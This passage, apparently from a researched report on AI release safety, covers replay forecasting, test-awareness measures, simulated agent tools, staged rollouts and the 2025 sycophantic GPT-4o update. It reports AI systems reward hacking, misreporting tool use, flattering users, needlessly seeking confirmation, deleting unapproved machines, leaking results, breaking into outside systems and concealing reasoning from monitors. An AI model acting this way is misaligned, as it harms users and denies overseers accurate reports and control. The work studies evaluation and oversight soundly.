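Before it used replay, OpenAI relied heavily on hard prompts, which are real conversations chosen because they led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one, the company expects the behaviour to become more common. Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model.

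In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was still ahead, with nine correct out of ten to the hard prompts' seven, but that is very few cases.

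Neither method did much better than chance on smaller changes. Of the 14 cases in which the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replay got eight right and the hard prompts got nine.

Replay also estimates how often a behaviour will occur, which hard prompts can't do directly because they overrepresent problem cases. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. Across all three releases and 20 behaviours, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and copying the old rates would also produce a high correlation.

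### Forecasting no change

Williams and colleagues also compared replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a guess that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. The first two rows show where replay beat the guess most clearly.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
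| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassing content | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To score the forecasts, the researchers used a penalty that grows as the real count becomes more surprising under the forecast:

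> Penalty = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number flagged. Replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of the no-change guess. The researchers had predicted that replay would do better than the no-change guess, and the result did not support this.

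The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Replay did much worse than the no-change guess on fabricated facts, and better by almost as much on lying about tools. The registered figures had also mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look much worse. Even with that error, replay's advantage had not been statistically significant.

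Williams and colleagues point out that many rates changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. By the simpler ratio measure, replay was closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, so this defence is partly fair. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so if replay forecasts a doubling, the developer still has to decide whether to believe it.

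Replay gave better forecasts than the rates estimated from hard prompts. In the blind forecasts from April, replay had the lower penalty in eight of nine categories, a clearly significant result. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error that had made the hard-prompt estimates look worse than they were. With the error corrected, replay led in six categories and the result was only just significant. The researchers don't treat the corrected comparison as confirmation.

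The emotional reliance row deserves attention despite its small numbers, because this harm builds up with use. Replay predicted a rate slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was two and a half times as high. Replay also predicted a slightly lower rate of reinforcing delusional beliefs, and that rate rose too. Anyone relying on replay alone would have expected GPT-5.4 to be slightly safer for vulnerable users on both counts.

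### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1. A teacher might ask for the total price of 43 coach tickets at £18.50 each, a sum the model can work out itself. Instead, it uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as though it has searched the web. The answer, £795.50, may well be correct, but the teacher wrongly believes the model looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut that earns reward in training but isn't what its developers wanted.

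Replay is good at discovering habits like calculator hacking. None of GPT-5's old conversations contained it, and nobody would have thought to write a test for it. But when the researchers later had GPT-5.1 continue those conversations, the automated audit found it. OpenAI could therefore have known about the problem before releasing GPT-5.1 if the system had been running at the time.

The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. Replay gave 1.7 cases per 100,000, which would have meant the problem had almost disappeared. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the rate in GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the system in its current form.

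The evidence that the audit works also comes from a single, fairly common behaviour. When the researchers audited GPT-5.4's real conversations, they found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that no such misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit catches anything appearing at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. One detection after the fact is weak support for that assumption.

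### Imperfect reconstruction and changed traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the replay didn't reproduce the real product, or because people had different conversations with the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these two causes by replaying its own conversations through it. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap between the replay and real use had to come from how the replay was built, or from chance. Comparing these replays with the earlier ones, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, showed the effect of the change in conversations.

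Imperfect reconstruction caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect reconstruction, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was in software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will talk about.

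The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either part worked. The traffic also changes over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the product's instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

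OpenAI applied this check before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 itself, compared the results with the real rates and found a median error of 1.5. It then compared the replays of GPT-5.6 Sol with those of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real traffic. If the reconstruction distorts both models in the same way, much of the distortion cancels out.

### Whether a model can recognise a replay

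A replayed conversation contains a real person's typing mistakes, changes of subject and half-explained problems, so it should look less like a test than a purpose-written prompt does. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and decide whether it was real use or a test. They also searched the private reasoning of the copy being tested for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

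| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector called it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning showed metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The scheming tests check for deceptive or sabotaging behaviour. The detector also identified 98.9% to 100% of ordinary coding and mathematics tests as tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

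This is strong evidence that replay avoids the clues that reveal most tests, but weaker evidence that replays are undetectable. A replay shares almost all its text with a real conversation, so a detector that judges by the user's messages will flag about 5% of both, even if the last reply is slightly odd. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a newer model has to continue from an older model's replies, which it may recognize as unusual.

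Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the last figure isn't directly comparable. But Astra and Sol were given the same tasks, so Astra either suspected a test more often or was more likely to mention it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, which it said made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

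### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. It may do so hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. By the time of the replay, the files and websites may have changed. Giving an unreleased model live access could also cause the data leaks or damage that the test was meant to predict.

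Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent tries to open a file, for example, the simulator writes what the computer would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and the researchers replayed the tasks with GPT-5.5, which was then unreleased.

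To measure realism, they showed a third model the start of a task and two endings, one real and one replayed, and asked it to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the replay half the time. With a basic simulator, it chose the replay only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that a repeated command returned the original result, including any temporary failure
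- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely
- a searchable collection of real tool results from other tasks
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

Each kind of help increased realism, and all four together raised the figure to 49.5%. The simulator and the judge both ran on GPT-5.4, so a more capable judge might still have found differences. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, replays won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks also came from the subset for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code. A replay becomes harder to get right the further the new model strays from what the old one did.

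Two incidents of different kinds show why the boundary between simulated and real tools matters.

In a simulated cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be fake, so the institute could not tell whether it would have attacked real targets. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside companies or organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

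### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using replay since GPT-5.4, with mixed success in checking the results. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts rates of disallowed content, estimating that 0.056% of the model's replies might break the harassment policy. It calls the forecasting system experimental and warns that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The estimates also leave out the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected lower rates in real use.

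By the time GPT-5.6 was ready, OpenAI had changed the replay software so much that it could not properly compare GPT-5.5's real rates with the earlier forecasts. The fifth step works only if the company keeps its measurements the same from forecast to release, which conflicts with improving them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, replay showed no calculator hacking, about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty than GPT-5.5. For coding, replay predicted more actions at severity 3, OpenAI's label for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring found an increase of similar size when employees began using the model. In one case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, and later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be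 gone.

Replay worked here, giving useful warning of a serious change for the worse. The case involved OpenAI's own staff, whose work differs from the public's.

In September, OpenAI ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's results at severity 3 or above and 34 of Astra's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol. Among tasks in which neither model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity 3 flags.

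The comparison is weaker because the monitor relied on the models' private reasoning. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning showed and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see. Leaving out the tasks where a model said it suspected a test doesn't solve this, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

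### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

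*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, even though the conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year. But the error margin needed to cover 95% of all the forecasts was a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. WildChat users had little chance to give a model long tasks with tools, so their conversations rarely create the situations in which these failures occur.

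Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can often detect a false claim from the reply alone, but it needs the reasoning to detect uncertainty that the reply leaves out.

Because WildChat is public, it can be used to compare models from different companies. The researchers had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations about high-stakes misbehaviour. For those models, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.973). Sheahan and Carroll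 are unsure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or both methods may mainly measure how careful and accurate a model is in general. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. The researchers got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but this doesn't rule out favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Most of the sampled WildChat conversations were too short to show the harms that arise in long ones. About two-thirds contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An auditor looking for delusions that develop over weeks would find almost nothing to replay.

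### People and events outside the replay

Even OpenAI's private data leaves out part of real use. Williams and colleagues studied only chats that users had let the company use to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies had built on the models. Some of these gaps could matter for safety, because someone with a secret or a frightening symptom may well choose a temporary chat, and someone who wants a second opinion on a medical scan has to attach it.

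Old conversations also can't show what people will do with something new. If a company adds a more human voice or a longer memory, the replays will contain only messages that people wrote without it. The same problem arises if a release attracts many teenagers, or if news coverage persuades people to trust the model with decisions they used to make themselves. The traffic error of 2.5 came from two similar models used in similar ways, so it can't be used to estimate the error after a change like that.

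OpenAI also doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which problems are likely, then reducing their weight in the estimate to match their share of real traffic. This would make better use of each replay, but it requires knowing which conversations are risky.

The replay stops after the candidate model writes one reply, so it leaves out the user's response. This is the most important omission for harms that build up. One reply may be enough to estimate how often the tracked behaviours occur, since simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. But it doesn't show how the conversation would have developed with the new model. As in *DelusionEval*, the candidate has to continue a history that another model helped create. A model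 that encourages false beliefs from the start can therefore look safer than it is, because the old conversations contain too few of the situations it would create.

Replay also doesn't show whether anyone was hurt. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 real replies, but that rate doesn't measure the effect on the people who received them, who may have seen less of their friends or just closed the app. The logs contain each person's next message, but the person was answering the old model, so the message doesn't show how they would have responded to the new one.

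## Staged rollouts and A/B tests on live users

A replay stops before anyone can react to the new model's reply, so to learn how people respond, a developer has to let some of them use the model. A staged rollout limits how many people encounter a fault before the developer notices it. An A/B test adds a comparison that usage logs lack, between randomly chosen groups using the old and new versions. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference.

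### From staff to the public

A developer can open a new model to five groups in turn, though it may skip some of them.

| Who uses the model | What the developer can measure | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Failures during real work, alerts from monitoring software, colleagues' impressions | The model takes a serious action that nobody authorised |
| Invited testers, such as security specialists or clinicians | Faults that experts find by looking for them | A tester can reproduce a dangerous reply |
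| Volunteers in an opt-in preview | Ratings, complaints and written reports | Several volunteers report the same problem |
| A small random share of users (the A/B test) | Differences between the old and new versions in ratings, usage and rates of bad replies | Bad replies exceed a limit set beforehand |
| Everyone | Rare failures, slow harms and public complaints | Serious harm, which calls for a return to the old version |

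Staff and invited testers know how models fail and whom to tell, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens to a frightened teenager. *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), adds that many people at leading companies use carefully written prompts or special model versions, so their experience is even less like the average user's. Volunteers for a preview have agreed to try something unfinished, but they tend to be enthusiasts. The random share of users is the first group that resembles the public and the first whose members did not ask to take part.

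These stages protect people only if some result would make the developer stop. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. The rule covers severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but it did not cover flattery of users. About ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI released a chatbot that flattered its users.

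### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early example of a staged release is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could continue a piece of text in convincing prose. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how credible the text seemed to readers and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

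OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest, and anyone could download each version as it came out. OpenAI could not take a version back, so the main safeguard was the delay before each release. That delay had limited value once others could build the same model. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI did.

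A chatbot company keeps its model on its own servers, so it can replace the model for everyone within about a day. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it may also make it easier to justify releasing a model despite doubts about it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the company came to release an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The model had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

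In this part of training, several reward signals score the model's replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.88 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the same scores put the flattering reply ahead by 0.75 to 0.70.

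The combined model then went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Experts inside the company talked to it at length, in what they called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. For the most advanced models, this stage also included red teaming and tests for severe risks.
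- A small A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use.

The offline scores were generally good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their main concern was a change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited it. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process.

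OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few people were uneasy about it. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert estimates that such a review produces hundreds of measured signals, and thinks AI researchers find it hard to trust an impression over a number. With so many numbers, they can easily assume they have measured everything that matters.

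The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Over the weekend, people posted replies in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and supported reckless decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US government agencies, collects some of these replies. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Screenshots can leave out earlier messages, but OpenAI itself described behaviour almost as serious, saying the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

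By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see there was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. The change reduced much of the effect. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

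Some of Lambert's colleagues suspect that OpenAI wanted a more flattering model and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He disagrees, because people who train model behaviour at several companies told him that keeping users hooked wasn't among their concerns. Georgetown Law puts more weight on commercial incentives and on cuts to OpenAI's safety staff and testing time over the preceding year. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can make an honest mistake in a review that it has given too little time.

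### Why the A/B test favoured the worse model

The A/B test correctly showed that people liked the new version, but it failed as a safety check because ratings and usage measure approval, which flattery increases. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Users in an A/B test also judge replies to their own prompts, including replies that flatter them.

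OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and to test it. A model trained to get more of them tends to do well in a comparison that counts them, whether or not it helps anyone. Ratings had the same weakness in Anthropic's later study of Claude.

An average rating can hide serious harm to a few users. If a new version pleases 990 of every 1,000 people slightly more and convinces one that he is a prophet, the average rises. A system's memory of its users makes such cases harder to anticipate. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it did so generally. Lambert points out that to test this before release, a developer would need invented users covering the whole range of normal use. An A/B test includes real users and the memories the system has stored about them, but the developer still has to look for the people who fared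 worst.

Measuring sycophancy directly would have made this A/B test far more useful. Suppose the update had doubled the share of sycophantic replies from 2% to 4%. If a reliable grader had checked 10,000 replies from each group, it would have found about 200 sycophantic replies in one and 400 in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The test could have shown this within hours. Other harms take longer to appear, and a better grader wouldn't detect them sooner.

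### A one-week test of a harm that takes a month

In this example, a company whose assistant has 500 million users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, gives it a warmer personality. All the other numbers are invented. At any time, two users in 1,000 are seriously dependent on the old version. The new version adds one more case per 1,000, but only after 30 days of use.

The company gives the new version to 1% of users, or 5 million people, and compares them with 5 million who keep the old one. After a week, it expects about 10,000 dependent people in each group. The numbers will differ a little by chance, and the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

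> Margin = 1.96 × √(variance in one group + variance in the other)

The variance in each group is n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of people and p is the share who are dependent. The margin of error here is about 277 people, so the company can truthfully announce that it found no increase in dependence in a test of 10 million people.

| Test | Extra cases expected by the end | Margin of error | Detects the harm? |
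|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million people per group, one week | 0 | ±277 | No |
| 250 million people per group, one week | 0 | ±1,958 | No |
| 50,000 people per group, five weeks | 50 | ±31 | About nine times in ten |

Enlarging the test to every user makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still covers only the first week. The five-week test usually finds the harm with a hundredth as many people as the first test. If the company instead relies on the one-week result and releases the new personality to everyone, about 500,000 more people will be dependent on it a month later.

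People may start talking to the warmer version for longer in the first week, which might be an early warning. But a company that treats heavier use as success would count this in the new version's favour. It could interpret the increase properly only if earlier research had linked it to later dependence.

A company that can't wait five weeks can keep a random group on the old version after releasing the new one to everyone else. A month later, it could still measure the damage through a fair comparison, but most users would have been talking to the new version all that time.

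### What OpenAI promised and what it changed

OpenAI's two statements contained more than a dozen promises, some of them vague. The table compares the most specific ones with what OpenAI has since made public.

| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Improve A/B tests | Live experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 looked for bad replies about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance |
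| Explain the known limitations of smaller updates | OpenAI disclosed that the August 2026 update did worse on self-harm in simulated conversations |
| Offer several default personalities | OpenAI added preset personalities to ChatGPT in August 2025 |
| Let problems of behaviour or personality block a release | OpenAI has held back at least one model over safety standards, but has not said that personality was a reason |
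| Add an opt-in trial before some updates, and give testers' impressions more weight | Little that an outsider can check |

Georgetown Law wrote in July 2025 that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm the corrections, because the company had published only summaries and arranged no independent check. The following month, OpenAI published an estimate from real traffic that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This is good evidence of a change, though OpenAI alone defined, measured and reported it.

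The August 2026 release is harder to judge than the April 2025 one. In both cases, OpenAI let a reassuring live test outweigh an earlier warning. The 2026 test measured harmful replies instead of user approval, so it deserved more weight than the 2025 test, but outsiders can't tell how much more without knowing its size and length.

OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate feedback. That would help with advice people come to regret, but it would do less for someone like Allan Brooks, whose delusion grew after OpenAI had restored the supposedly more balanced version.

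### Whether developers should learn from live use

Developers who favour gradual release argue that nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't imagined. Strong recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring. It did things its users had not wanted, including kinds of behaviour that existing tests had missed. In one case it published its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

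OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model, and built a monitor that followed a whole task instead of judging each action alone. When it recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the monitor and other new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. OpenAI then resumed limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious failure of the safeguards. If OpenAI had relied on its original tests and released the model widely, many more people would have encountered these failures.

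Critics object that live tests make users experimental subjects without their consent. Researchers running a medical trial tell volunteers about the risks, follow up with them afterwards and have rules for stopping. A ChatGPT user in April 2025 could receive a model that some testers had doubts about and never learn that it was different. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed users, after the rollback, that it had given them replies it now considered a safety concern. Users who had acted on those replies had a strong interest in knowing this.

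A developer can answer that every update changes people's experience without their consent, and that an A/B test exposes fewer of them to an unproven version. Releasing the update to everyone at once would also teach the company less, and a test on volunteers alone would miss people who never volunteer. These are good reasons to choose people at random, but they don't explain why a company couldn't tell users that it runs such tests, let them decline the riskier ones, or contact them when something goes wrong.

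The other objection is that restoring an old model doesn't undo the harm the new one did to users, who may have stopped taking medication or broken with their families. Even the staff trial had an effect that OpenAI couldn't reverse. The company quickly withdrew the results its model had published, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leak did little damage because it concerned a public contest in training small language models, but private data would have been just as hard to recall.

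Withdrawing a model can itself upset people who have grown attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

Developers can reply that delaying a release can also harm people, since the new model may give better advice or handle a crisis more safely than the one in use. This argument is strongest when tests show that the new version is safer. It was weak in April 2025, when waiting meant keeping the existing GPT-4o for a few more weeks.

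The GPT-4o episode is also weaker evidence for learning from live use than it first appears. The public exposed the fault within three days, but some testers had already sensed it, and researchers had published tests for sycophancy that OpenAI could have run. The small A/B test should have protected everyone else, but it made the company more confident. The long-running model is better evidence, because OpenAI's existing tests had missed its failures and the first people exposed to it were employees under close monitoring.

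Gradual release therefore works best for failures that appear quickly, that someone will notice and that the company can reverse. Growing dependence and private delusions meet none of these conditions, which strengthens the case for testing for such harms in trials with consenting volunteers.

### Release stages at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's current procedure. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the review before staff use checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Staff then use the model with access to the internet and company systems. Before public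 release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from staff use, and outside organisations test its most capable models.

OpenAI tightened these rules after one of its research models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test in July. No customer had access to that model, so keeping a model from the public doesn't protect everyone outside the company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had paused work on its Astra model. OpenAI later said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet safety standards. The reviews can therefore delay a commercially important release, although OpenAI still decides what counts as passing.

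These stages mainly address dangerous capabilities and models that act against instructions. After release, OpenAI looks for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, or copying its models, and for models that behave in unintended ways, according to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A user who slowly comes to depend on ChatGPT fits none of these categories. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance separately, but staff use is unlikely to reveal much about it, since employees mostly use the model for work.

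Anthropic lets only selected users run its most capable model with fewer restrictions. When it first previewed its Mythos models, it made wider access depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with those safeguards in place. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

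The current versions, released on 9 November, follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

Limiting access to verified users is a sensible way to keep a dangerous ability from attackers while letting defenders use it. Anthropic can also widen access gradually and refuse applicants it doesn't trust. But these restrictions concern what a user might do to others. Someone who wants advice about a marriage or a frightening symptom gets the same underlying model through Fable 5.2 without applying, and the verification programmes provide no evidence about how that person will fare after a month.
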